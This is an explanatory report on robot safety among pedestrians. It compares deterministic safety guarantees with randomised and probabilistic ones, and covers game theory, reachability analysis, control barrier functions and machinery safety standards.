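# Deterministic safety guarantees and randomised strategies in repeated human-robot interaction

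## What is a deterministic safety guarantee, and what is a randomised strategy?

Robots that move among people, such as delivery robots and driverless cars, have to settle many times a day who gives way. A *deterministic safety guarantee*, an idea from control theory, is a proof, within some model of what people and machines can do, that the robot never breaks a stated safety condition, whatever the person does. Under a *randomised strategy*, an idea from game theory, the robot draws its action from a probability distribution, so it may yield on most days and push ahead on a few. A robot can have both a safety guarantee and a randomised strategy, or neither.

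Repeated interaction between people and robots is now ordinary. At Ohio State University, 125 Avride robots made nearly 235,000 deliveries in the 2025–2026 academic year, typically about 1,500 a day, according to Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026). A student who walks the same way to class every morning will meet these robots repeatedly.

### One crossing, every day

In this example, a delivery robot and a pedestrian cross paths at the same corner each morning. At each meeting, called an *encounter*, they arrive at about the same moment, and each must yield or go without waiting to see what the other does. The table gives the seconds each loses, with the robot's loss first.

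| | Pedestrian yields | Pedestrian goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot yields** | b, b | 1, 0 |
| **Robot goes** | 0, 1 | C, C |

If one goes and the other yields, the one who goes loses nothing and the one who yields loses a second. If both yield, both hesitate briefly before one of them moves, and each loses b seconds, where b is between 0 and 1. If both go, they crash, and each loses C seconds, where C is far above 1. The idea of measuring losses in seconds comes from Soni and Fox (2026), who ask in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* how much time a person would give up to avoid a collision. Their game runs over many small steps as the two approach each other, but the table reduces it to a single decision. The table also simplifies by giving both sides the same C, although the pedestrian risks injury and the robot risks only damage.

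A table of this kind is a *game*, with players, actions, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A *pure strategy* fixes one action for each situation, for instance "yield whenever someone is at the kerb". A randomised or *mixed* strategy sets only the probability of using each pure strategy. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined mixed strategies this way and took a player's payoff to be its expectation, the probability-weighted average over all possible draws.

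Let b be half a second and C, the loss from a crash, be 100 seconds, the value Soni and Fox programmed into their vehicle. Suppose the robot goes in one encounter out of ten and the pedestrian, independently, in one out of five. Then both go in 2% of encounters, which adds 2 seconds to the robot's average loss. The robot yields to a pedestrian who goes in 18% (adding 0.18 seconds), both yield in 72% (adding 0.36 seconds), and in the remaining 8% the robot passes without losing time. The robot's expected loss is therefore 2.54 seconds per encounter, although its loss in any single encounter is 0, 0.5, 1 or 100 seconds.

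Against this pedestrian, the robot would do better to yield every time than to randomise. Always yielding gives an average loss of 0.6 seconds, always going gives 20, and the mixture falls in between. A mixed strategy's expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs to the pure strategies in it. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2004) uses this to show, for games in which each player has two actions, that a genuine mixture is never the only best reply. Randomising therefore gains nothing in average payoff against a person whose habits never change, and any such gain must come from people reacting to the robot.

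Now suppose the pedestrian is timid and goes only once in a thousand encounters. The robot's average penalty is 0.1 seconds for going and about 0.5 seconds for yielding. The *expected-utility solution*, the strategy with the best average payoff, is therefore to go every time, which results in a crash once in a thousand encounters. This happens because harm is counted as a large but finite penalty, which enough small time savings can outweigh.

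A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. "Robot yields, pedestrian goes" is an equilibrium because the robot's loss would rise from 1 to C if it alone switched to going, and the pedestrian's would rise from 0 to b if they alone switched to yielding. "Pedestrian yields, robot goes" is also an equilibrium. "Both yield" is not, because either player could avoid the loss of b by going. The table has one more equilibrium, in which both players randomise, leaving a small chance that neither yields. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. An equilibrium does not guarantee safety, because it only rules out gains from changing strategy alone and can still include a crash.

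### Three promises about safety

Engineers separate safety from lost time by writing down a *safety constraint*, a condition that the robot must not violate. A common constraint for a robot among people is that it is never moving when it touches a person. In the table, this constraint rules out the bottom right cell. *Safe Learning in Robotics* and later work describe guarantees of quite different strengths that a robot will satisfy such a constraint.

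The strongest guarantee is that the constraint holds in every outcome. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a review of the field, writes the constraint as c(x, u, w) ≤ 0, where x is the state of the system, u is the robot's command and w is any disturbance, and requires it to hold at every time step. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) write in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that when the disturbances are uncertain, the constraint must hold for every disturbance the model allows. If the pedestrian's choice is treated as one of those disturbances, a robot that always yields meets this guarantee, because the top row of the table contains no crash. *Worst-case planning* means choosing the action whose result is best when the person responds in the most damaging way allowed.

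On a real pavement the robot also has momentum. Schoellig and colleagues stress that satisfying a constraint now does not ensure satisfying it later. A robot rolling quickly towards someone half a metre away has not touched anyone yet, but it may no longer be able to stop in time. A guarantee therefore rests on a *safe set*, the states from which the robot can avoid a violation forever, whatever the person does. A *safety filter* is a program that checks each proposed action and replaces any that would take the robot out of that set.

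A weaker guarantee is that the constraint holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number such as 0.01. *Safe Learning in Robotics* applies this probability to each time step. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to a whole run, so the robot must stay in a chosen set of safe positions from the first step to the last with probability at least 1 − δ. With a per-step guarantee of 99.9%, the robot may still violate the constraint in as many as one in ten encounters of 100 time steps.

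The third promise limits the average. The designer chooses a cost for violations and requires the expected total cost to stay at or below a budget d. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where robots learn by trial and error, often define safety this way, and they call the resulting problem a constrained Markov decision process. Two robots can have the same average cost but very different chances of a violation. Suppose the cost is the number of seconds a moving robot is in contact with a person. One robot brushes against somebody for one second in one encounter out of 100, and another pins somebody for 100 seconds in one encounter out of 10,000. Both average 0.01 seconds per encounter, but the first is a hundred times as likely to commit a violation. Mestres and colleagues note that a limit on the average can imply a limit on the probability if the cost is well chosen, but that the two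 are not equivalent. For example, if the cost is the number of steps with a violation, the chance of a violation cannot exceed the expected cost, because any run with a violation has at least one such step.

A penalty with no budget is looser still, and C in the table is such a penalty. For convex problems, a mathematically well-behaved class, Schoellig and colleagues report that a large enough linear penalty gives the same solution as a hard constraint, whenever that solution exists. In the crossing, however, no finite C makes the robot yield to every pedestrian, because the robot multiplies C by the probability that the pedestrian goes, which can be arbitrarily small. Raising C from 100 to 1,000 makes the robot yield to a pedestrian who goes once in a thousand encounters, but not to one who goes once in a million.

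The two weaker promises are a stated minimum probability of safety and a limit on average violations. Control theorists usually call these probabilistic and expected-value constraints, respectively. This report uses *probabilistic assurance* for both.

### Two sources of chance

When somebody describes a robot as "99% safe", the missing one per cent can come from two sources. *Randomness for Free* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2010) identifies them for games in general as randomness in the transition function, which describes how the world moves from one state to the next, and randomness in the strategies. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) makes the same distinction between chance built into a game and players who toss a coin when undecided. For the robot at the corner, the strategy's randomness is the robot's own random choices, while the world's randomness is everything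 the robot cannot foresee about people, sensors and motors.

Conditions around a robot can contribute to an accident even without a randomised strategy. On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot operated by Starship Technologies entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn on a red light. A city bus braked sharply and hit it, and standing passengers fell. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) put the number of injured at nine. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a database of such cases, Starship blamed a misread signal and pointed to the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the traffic lights. The company's explanation doesn't involve a deliberate random choice by the robot. The injured were bus passengers whom the robot never touched, so a proven guarantee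 that it never moves while touching a person would have held throughout.

People are harder to model than the rest of the robot's world. Some earlier work treated the person as an adversary who may do anything the rules allow, and some as a random process with known probabilities. Muvvala, Wells and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains*, propose games that can express both. The choice of model determines which safety guarantee is possible. An adversarial model doesn't require the designer to know how likely each human action is. With a random model, the guarantee can be no more reliable than the probabilities it uses, and *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (2020) adds that such a model may fail to capture dangerous but unlikely behaviour.

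People can also look random without choosing at random. If a fifth of all pedestrians always go and the rest always yield, a robot that meets strangers faces the same odds as if each of them went one time in five. Osborne treats the two cases as equivalent. They are no longer equivalent when the robot meets the same pedestrian every morning, because after a week or two it can tell whether that pedestrian always goes or always yields.

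A robot can randomise its strategy and still offer a deterministic safety guarantee. Suppose it has stopped at the corner and draws at random whether to wait one, two or three seconds before it checks the crossing again. If standing still is safe, every action it can draw is safe, so the guarantee holds. Now suppose the robot instead moves whenever it predicts a collision probability below 1%, the threshold in the system that *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) describes. If it picks its motion by a fixed rule under that threshold, it plays a pure strategy, which means it takes the same action in the same situation every time, but it offers only probabilistic assurance. The paper also notes that even "absolute safety" is absolute only according to the model.

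Published figures often combine the two sources. In the formulation of Mestres and colleagues, the probability of staying safe depends on the starting state, the robot's own policy and the way the world responds. A δ of 0.01 could therefore describe a robot that randomly takes an unsafe action in one run out of a hundred, or a robot that never randomises but has a poor camera. A designer can remove the randomisation by changing a line of code, but a better camera would still leave some error.

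### What repetition adds

If a robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a violation in each encounter, and encounters are independent, the chance of at least one violation over a year of daily encounters is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%. The risk accumulates faster across a fleet. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) reports more than 125,000 road crossings a day, and at that rate a one-in-a-million chance per crossing would produce a violation about every eight days. Under a true deterministic guarantee, the probability of a violation stays at zero however many encounters there are, but more encounters mean more exposure to whatever the model left out.

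People also learn how the robot behaves. A pedestrian who has watched it yield every morning knows that she loses 0 by going and b by yielding, so she goes. From then on the robot loses a second at every encounter, although its safety constraint still holds. Taking advantage of a robot's predictable yielding is called *exploitation*. *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2022) models a person who does not exploit a cautious vehicle after one meeting, but starts to do so after enough meetings to be sure that it always acts cautiously.

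People can also learn the odds of a randomised strategy, even though they cannot predict any single draw. They learn the odds of common events much sooner than those of rare ones. If the robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of not yielding at each encounter, a pedestrian who meets it daily has a 69% chance of never seeing this in a year, and may well conclude that it always yields. Zhang and colleagues similarly assume that crashes are too rare for people to estimate their odds from experience. When people change their behaviour, they also change the odds from which the designer computed δ. For example, a robot tested among cautious newcomers may be working a year later among people who no longer look up when it approaches.

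## When is a high probability of safety not enough?

Whether a high probability of safety is enough depends on what it covers, which may be a tenth of a second, a whole delivery or an average over years. It also depends on how many people the robot meets, how bad a violation would be, and whether people keep behaving as they did when the designer calculated the probability.

### What a limit on average harm permits

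A robot can meet a limit on expected cost and still commit a violation in every run, as Chen, Subramanian and Paternain point out in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Suppose a run lasts 100 time steps and the designer requires the robot to satisfy its safety constraint for 99% of them on average. A robot that moves while touching someone for exactly one step in every run meets that limit but violates the constraint every time.

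Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) give a simple example in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*. The robot chooses between left and right. Going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and then the robot chooses again. Going right ends the run. If the robot goes left with probability p each time, it does exactly k units of damage with probability pᵏ(1 − p), and p/(1 − p) units on average. The robot earns reward only by doing damage, so the best policy of this kind does as much damage as the designer allows. If the designer limits expected damage to c, then p/(1 − p) = c, so p = c/(1 + c).

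For c = 5, the robot goes left with probability 5/6. Average damage is 5, as required, but a sixth of runs end with no damage, about a third with more than 5 units, and one in 38 with 20 or more. A smaller c makes damage rarer but does not rule it out. At c = 0.01, the robot still does damage in one run out of 101.

Castellano and colleagues compare this with an *almost-sure constraint*, under which total damage must stay at or below a budget Δ with probability one. The best policy is then to go left exactly Δ times and stop. With Δ = 5, this policy has the same average damage and reward as the randomising policy with c = 5, so a limit on expected damage gives the designer no reason to prefer it. The two policies differ only in spread, which is zero for the policy that goes left a fixed number of times.

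The robot needs memory to count damage. A policy that depends only on the current situation is the same after five units of damage as after none, and the only such policy that satisfies the almost-sure constraint always goes right. Castellano and colleagues therefore have the robot track its remaining budget. They calculate the smallest budget that makes each action safe, and the robot may not take an action that needs more than it has left. The calculation uses the worst outcome that has any chance of happening, however small, as if an adversary chose it. If damage means injury to a person, the natural budget is Δ = 0, and the robot never goes left.

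### Long-run averages and chance constraints

Some methods limit the average violation per encounter over an infinitely long period, so any finite number of violations has no effect on the average. A robot that hits somebody in each of its first thousand encounters and nobody afterwards has a long-run average of zero. Even over a finite period, a long run of safe encounters can offset a cluster of violations. Robots that learn by trial and error raise a similar problem. Castellano and colleagues note that the usual training methods guarantee only that the robot will eventually meet its limit, and do not bound the number of violations before then.

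A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a violation. *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints* (El Chamie and Açıkmeşe, 2015) applies one to each moment separately. In its example, autonomous vehicles search a disaster area, and safety rules limit the probability that a vehicle is in a certain region at any given time. A vehicle can stay within a 1% limit at every moment and still be quite likely to enter the region during the mission.

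Chen and colleagues, like Mestres and colleagues, apply the chance constraint to the whole run. A designer can also meet this constraint by requiring the robot to be safe for a large enough share of steps on average, which is 99.99% for a run of 100 steps and δ = 0.01. This average limit is stricter than necessary. A robot that violates safety at all 100 steps in one run out of 200, and is otherwise safe, is safe in 99.5% of runs and at 99.5% of steps. It therefore satisfies the chance constraint, which requires 99% of runs to be safe, but breaks the average limit. Chen and colleagues prove that the best reward under the chance constraint is at least as high as under the average limit, and that the two problems are equivalent when δ is zero.

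A chance constraint ignores how serious a violation is. Once a robot has touched somebody while moving, the run already counts as a violation, and the constraint does not discourage the robot from doing so again before the run ends. A limit on expected cost does count later violations. A designer who cares about both frequency and severity therefore needs both limits, or a constraint that rules out violations altogether.

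### How small chances add up

If each encounter has a one-in-a-million chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in a million independent encounters is about 63%. Reducing this to 1% requires lowering the chance per encounter to about one in a hundred million.

Within a single run, guarantees that apply to each time step weaken even faster. If a robot is safe at each step with probability 95%, and steps are independent, it completes 100 steps without a violation only 0.6% of the time. Real steps are not independent, so the share of runs without a violation can be higher or lower than this. If 5% of runs are foggy, and the robot fails at every step of those runs and never in clear weather, 95% of runs are free of violations. If it instead fails at five of the 100 steps in every run, no run is free of violations, although the probability of safety per step is still 95%.

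In a large fleet, the chance of a violation per interaction must be so small that testing cannot easily confirm it. Suppose a company's robots make 125,000 road crossings a day, the number that Starship Technologies reports, and the company wants the chance of any violation in a year to stay below 1%. The chance per crossing must then be below one in 4.5 billion. To show this with 95% confidence, the company would need roughly 14 billion crossings without a violation, which would take the fleet about 300 years.

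### Learning a safety margin from prediction errors

Pedestrians are hard to predict, so some engineers measure how wrong their predictions tend to be and make the robot more cautious to match. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) does this with *conformal risk control*, a statistical method that uses a record of past errors to limit the expected size of future ones. The method doesn't assume that the errors follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve.

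Their robot has a safety filter built on a *control barrier function*, a number h that is zero or positive whenever the situation is safe. Here h is the squared distance between robot and person, minus the square of one metre. At each time step the filter also uses a second number, B, which depends on the current value of h and the rate at which h is changing. If the situation is safe now and B is zero or positive, h will not drop below zero before the next step. But B depends on what the person is about to do, so the robot can only predict it. The filter therefore requires the predicted value to be at least λ, a safety margin, instead of at least zero.

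To choose λ, Gonzales and colleagues simulate many meetings and record the gap between the true and predicted values of B. The loss at each step is the amount by which the gap exceeds λ, or zero if it does not. They take the smallest λ for which the weighted average loss, plus a correction for limited data, is at most a chosen level α. The expected loss at a new step is then at most α + β, where β reflects how much new encounters differ statistically from the recorded ones. They train a small neural network to choose λ from the current situation, so the robot becomes more cautious when a person is harder to predict.

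Markov's inequality turns this into a probability. A non-negative quantity with average m exceeds ε with probability at most m/ε. If the robot adds a further margin ε = (α + β)/γ to λ, it stays safe until the next step with probability at least 1 − γ. For 99% safety, γ is 0.01, and with α = 0.01 the further margin is at least 1. The paper's experiments pair α = 0.01 with γ = 0.99, for which the theorem would guarantee only a 1% probability of safety. This looks like a slip, since the stated target is 99%. The proof also assumes that the prediction error and the controls are bounded, and that the robot starts the step in a safe state.

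Gonzales and colleagues tested the method in simulation. For the crowd tests, they used a pedestrian model trained on recordings of real crowds and ran five scenarios 100 times each. A violation means the robot broke its safety constraint, with or without a collision.

| Method, in a crowd | Collisions | Violations | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with no margin for prediction errors | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
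| Filter with a fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Filter with an adjusting margin | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |
| Sampling-based planner with no guarantee | 34.4% | 81.2% | 77.6% |

The adjusting margin cut collisions by more than 90% and still let the robot reach its goal in most runs. In a simpler test, where one person walked towards the robot in a corridor, collisions fell from 16% to 2%. The fixed margin prevented all collisions in this test, but the robot reached its goal in only 14% of runs.

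A collision in 3% of runs would be intolerable for a robot on a pavement, and a guarantee of 99% safety per step does not rule it out. A corridor run lasts eight seconds, or 80 steps. If the steps were independent, a robot that was exactly 99% safe at each one would commit a violation in 55% of runs. The measured rate was 15% of runs. Gonzales and colleagues nevertheless report that the robot does not quite meet its 99% target, because the network estimates the margin imperfectly, and they conclude that they cannot fully guarantee the system's safety in practice.

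### When people respond to the robot

A conformal guarantee carries over to new encounters only as far as they resemble the recorded ones. Gonzales and colleagues expect β to be small when behaviour drifts gradually, but say it is difficult to compute. If a designer assumes that β is zero and sets the further margin ε to 1, but β is actually 0.05, the guarantee drops from 99% to 94%, and the designer has no direct way to notice.

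In this system, some of the difference exists from the start. The recordings used for the crowd model contain pedestrians but no robots. During calibration, the simulated people also met a robot whose filter was given their next action and left no margin for prediction errors. The finished robot is more cautious, so people may walk differently around it.

A high probability of safety can fall as people get to know the robot. Suppose a delivery robot fails to stop in time once in every 10,000 occasions when somebody steps out in front of it. During testing, pedestrians step out in one encounter out of 100, so the chance of a safety violation is one in a million per encounter. If pedestrians later learn that the robot yields and step out every time, the chance rises a hundredfold, to one in 10,000, even though the robot is as reliable at stopping as it was before.

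A designer can keep recalibrating with a related method, *adaptive conformal prediction*, which adjusts its margins as new errors come in and does not assume that behaviour stays the same. However, it controls the share of errors over a long period, so it has all the weaknesses of a long-run average. Gonzales and colleagues make the same criticism of a rival safety filter, which limits only the average violation over time. Each new margin also changes how the robot moves, and people may change their behaviour in response.

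A deterministic guarantee, by contrast, still holds when pedestrians become bolder, as long as they stay within the model's limits, such as its maximum speed for a person.

### Grounds for refusing a probability

The kind of harm matters as well as its frequency. If a robot occasionally blocks somebody's path for a few seconds, a limit on the average delay is reasonable because smoother encounters later can make up for it, but nothing later can make up for a death. Industrial safety engineers make a similar distinction when they use the risk graph (reproduced by Certifico) in ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine control systems. They first consider whether an injury would normally be reversible, then how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it. The most reliable controls are required when injuries would be serious, exposure is frequent and people have little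 chance of escape.

Some people would also object to a risk because the designer chose it. A brake failure is a fault that the manufacturer tried to prevent, whereas a robot that hits someone because its program randomly chose "go" was working as designed. A consequentialist, who judges choices by their results, can reply that the injury is the same in both cases, and that a manufacturer who knows a brake's failure rate and sells it anyway has also chosen a risk. This is a good reply when better brakes are unavailable or very expensive. It is weaker for a random draw, because the manufacturer could remove the draw, which may save the robot's owner only a few seconds while endangering the pedestrian.

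Often nobody knows the probabilities. A new type of robot has no record of encounters with children, drunk pedestrians or people who try to provoke it. An almost-sure constraint requires only a list of the possible outcomes.

Even that list of outcomes can be hard to learn from data. Castellano and colleagues give a formula for how many trials are enough to observe every possible outcome of every action with a given confidence. For a small problem with 100 states, two actions and outcomes as rare as one in a million, it gives about 15 million trials for each action in each state at 99% confidence. Observation will miss the rarest human behaviour, so a hard guarantee about people has to rest mainly on physical limits, such as how fast a person can run.

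### Parts fail anyway

An obvious objection to requiring deterministic guarantees is that no robot is completely safe. Brakes wear out, cameras fail to detect people, and computers crash. If a manufacturer has to accept a small probability of hardware failure, it seems arbitrary to forbid the same probability of failure in the software.

Safety standards specify what the robot must do and, separately, how reliable the parts that do it must be. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, requires every robot application to have a protective stop and a reduced-speed function. The stop ends all the hazardous movements that the protective devices control, and the reduced-speed function keeps the robot at or below 250 millimetres per second. Neither requirement allows occasional exceptions. Some collaborative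 robots may touch people, but the standard then limits force and pressure, and it treats contact that traps a part of the body separately from contact that merely pushes it away.

Probability enters through the *performance level*, which grades the reliability of a safety function from a to e. The default for the protective stop is level d. Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*, a sensor maker's guide, puts this at at least 10⁻⁷ but less than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The revised edition of ISO 13849-1 changed the term for this figure from a probability to an average frequency, which has no technical consequences according to DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* lists other ways to comply, including a rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour under a parallel grading system. According to IBF Solutions, designers may also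 depart from the default level if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment.

At a rate of just under 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, a thousand robots working ten hours a day would have up to three or four such failures a year. A failure can injure someone only if they are in the robot's way before anyone notices the fault. If people learn to rely on the robot to stop, they will be in its way more often, so the total risk still depends on human behaviour even when the stopping rule is fixed.

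A deliberate chance of not yielding can be far larger than the permitted chance of hardware failure. Suppose a robot has ten encounters an hour and goes ahead in one out of a thousand when it should stop. It then fails to yield an average of 0.01 times an hour, at least 10,000 times the rate at which level d allows a protective stop to fail. The comparison is rough, since a broken stop function stays broken until someone repairs it, but a designer who cites hardware failure to justify random risk-taking would have to make the random risk far smaller than in this example.

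The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, follows a similar order. It defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, but a manufacturer must eliminate a hazard where possible and may minimise the risk only where elimination is not possible. A program that sometimes drives on for efficiency would be hard to defend on this basis, because removing that option eliminates the hazard. Under the same law, hardware faults and errors in the control logic "shall not lead to hazardous situations", and nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received a stop command.

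The Regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to have an enclosed working area, devices that detect nearby people and obstacles, or both. Manufacturers must also consider foreseeable misuse, including misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". Whether this covers a pedestrian who steps in front of a robot because it always stops is debatable, since a passer-by is not exactly using the machine. If the state of the art makes some of the Regulation's objectives unattainable, the manufacturer must come as close to them as possible.

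The figures for factories only partly cover delivery robots. ISO (2025) excludes robots in places open to the public from the first part of ISO 10218. In mid-2026, ISO's page still listed the revised standard for service robots, ISO 13482, as a final draft in the approval phase. iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* includes delivery robots in its scope. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EU law has also provided, since 27 July 2026, for the Machinery Regulation to contain the main technical requirements for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, instead of the AI Act.

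A failure rate for parts leaves out errors by trained software, such as when a camera system works as built but still overlooks someone. The misread signal that Starship blamed for the Tallinn accident is another error that can happen without any part breaking. For a robot on a pavement, such errors may well be more common than brake failures. Better sensors and a rule that makes the robot slow down when it cannot see clearly can reduce them, but their frequency still depends on the streets, the weather and the people the robot meets.

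## How can a robot guarantee safety whatever the person does?

A robot can guarantee safety if it always has a course of action that keeps it safe even when the person responds in the most damaging way. Designers look for such courses of action by treating an encounter as a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The robot tries to keep its safety constraint, and an imagined person tries to make it violate the constraint. This assumption is useful even though few pedestrians want a robot to hit them, because a robot that is safe against a determined opponent is also safe against a distracted pedestrian.

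### Who commits first

Suppose a robot and a person meet head-on in a corridor, and each can move towards the window or the wall. They collide if both pick the same side. Let a collision cost 1 and a clean pass cost 0, with the robot trying to lower the cost and the imagined person trying to raise it. If the person has to commit first, the robot takes the other side and the cost is 0, which is the *lower value* of the game. If the robot has to commit first, the person picks the same side and the cost is 1, which is the *upper value*. With u for the robot's action, w for the person's and J for the cost:

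- lower value = max over w of (min over u of J(u, w))
- upper value = min over u of (max over w of J(u, w))

The upper value is never below the lower one, because a robot that knows the person's choice can do at least as well as one that does not.

Christie and Losey (2025) argue in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* that a guarantee needs the upper value. A planner that used the lower value would rate the corridor as safe, but only by assuming that the robot can dodge, which requires knowing in advance where the person will go. If the robot can also stop before they meet, the upper value drops to 0. The person may still bump into the stationary robot, but that doesn't violate the constraint. Many practical guarantees rely on an action like stopping, which works even if the robot can't predict what the person will do.

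Whether the cautious value is called the upper or the lower value depends on the sign convention. In the tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), the robot maximises a safety margin instead of minimising a cost, so the cautious value is the lower one. Under both conventions, the cautious value assumes that the person chooses after seeing what the robot does.

How far ahead the robot commits also matters in a longer encounter. Christie and Losey's robot commits to a whole sequence of actions, and the imagined person responds to all of it. Bansal and colleagues let the person react to the robot's current command but not to its future ones, while the robot can adapt as the encounter unfolds. This model is less pessimistic but still a worst case, because no real person can see commands the robot hasn't chosen yet.

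### Computing the safe set

In a small example of how to find the safe set, a robot drives straight towards a person. Its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per time step and can change by at most one at each step. The robot picks its new speed, the person sees it and advances by one cell or none, and the gap shrinks by the sum of their movements. The constraint is that the robot must not be moving when the gap is zero.

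The calculation starts with all states that currently meet the constraint, which requires a gap of at least one cell when the robot is moving. In each round, it deletes every state in which, whatever the robot chooses, some reply by the person leads out of the remaining set. For example, at speed 3 with a gap of 3, the robot can slow only to 2. If the person steps forward, the gap falls to zero while the robot is still moving, so the first round deletes this state.

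The first round keeps speed 3 with a gap of 4, because the robot can reach speed 2 with a gap of 1, which still meets the constraint. But the first round also deletes speed 2 with a gap of 1, so the second round deletes speed 3 with a gap of 4. The third round deletes nothing, so the calculation stops. The table gives the smallest remaining gap at each speed.

| Robot's speed | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
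|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

From every remaining state, the robot has a choice that leads to another remaining state whatever the person does. No remaining state violates the constraint, so the robot can stay safe forever by making these choices. From every deleted state, the person can force a violation, so no larger safe set exists. With finitely many states, the calculation always ends, because every round except the last deletes at least one state.

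Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, use an equation that does the same job with numbers instead of deletions. Without the part that makes the robot reach a goal, it is

V(x) = min { g(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }.

Here g(x) is the safety margin in state x, which is negative if the state violates the constraint, and f gives the next state. V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if both sides play their best. It is the smaller of the margin now and the best margin the robot can secure from the next step on. A computer can start with V = g and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until V stops changing. The safe set is every state where V is zero or more.

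### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Real positions and speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many states. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* handles this by working backwards in time from the violations. It computes the *backward reachable tube*, which contains all states from which the person can force a violation within a given period, whatever the robot does. Bansal and colleagues distinguish the tube from the backward reachable *set*, which covers only violations at the end of the period. Safety requires the tube because a collision counts even if the robot has moved clear of the person by the end of the period.

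The method turns a yes-or-no question, whether a violation happens, into a question of how close the system comes to one. Let ℓ(x) be a margin that is zero or less in a violation, and V(x, t) the smallest margin between time t and the end of the period. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, write the equation for V as

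min { ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w), ℓ(x) − V } = 0.

Here f is the rate at which the state changes, and ∇V is the gradient of V, so their product is the rate at which the motion changes the margin. The robot chooses u to maximise this rate, and the person chooses w to minimise it. The term ℓ(x) − V keeps V from rising above the present margin, so a violation counts even if the robot and the person separate afterwards. At the end of the period V equals ℓ, and the computer works backwards from there. The solution also gives the robot its best evasive command in each state.

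The main drawback is computing time. Solvers usually store V on a grid, and with 100 grid points per variable, four variables need 100 million points and eight need 10¹⁶. Hu and colleagues write that the traditional limit is about five continuous variables. Describing the position, heading and speed of one robot and one person already takes eight, but Tian and colleagues reduce the number by tracking only the relative state of the two.

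*An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) shows that common versions of the theorems that turn V into a safe set omit two required mathematical conditions. In one counterexample, the opponent can push left or right but never stay still, and a state counts as lost under a standard theorem although the controller can escape. In another, a theorem wrongly implies that the controller can reach a target. Both errors occur where V is exactly zero, and Hirsch and colleagues see no immediate concern for practitioners. Treating such states as unsafe can only make a design more cautious than necessary.

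### Control barrier functions

With a control barrier function, which Gonzales and colleagues also used in their conformal method, the designer does not have to solve the whole game. The designer chooses a function b(x) that is zero or more only in safe states, and requires every command to keep the rate of change of b at or above −αb(x), where α is a positive constant. The robot may approach danger quickly while b is large, but b may not fall any further once it reaches zero. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, explains that the filter then applies whichever command meets this requirement and is closest to the proposed one. To guarantee safety whatever the person does, the requirement has to hold for the most damaging human movement.

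Suppose a robot can set its speed v towards a person instantly, b is its distance from the person in metres, α is 1 per second and the person approaches at up to 1.6 m/s. The distance can then shrink at up to v + 1.6, so the requirement is v ≤ b − 1.6. At 3 metres the robot may advance at up to 1.4 m/s, at 1.6 metres it must not advance, and any closer it must back away. If it can reverse at no more than 1 m/s, no command meets the requirement at distances below 0.6 metres, so b is not a valid barrier function for this robot. The designer must show that some available command always satisfies the inequality before relying on it to guarantee safety.

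Hu and colleagues note that there is no general method for constructing barrier functions, and that designers often protect a set much smaller than the true safe set. This makes the robot more cautious than necessary but not less safe. Where Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is computationally feasible, its value function V is the best possible barrier function.

### The safety filter and its fallback

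Suppose the robot in the grid example has a safety filter and is moving at speed 2 with a gap of 6 when its planner proposes speeding up to 3. If the person steps forward, the gap will be 2, but speed 3 requires a gap of 6, so the filter rejects the command. Staying at speed 2 leaves a gap of at least 3, which is just enough, so the filter would allow it. The planner can pursue any goal and use any method, including an unverified neural network, because the guarantee comes from the filter.

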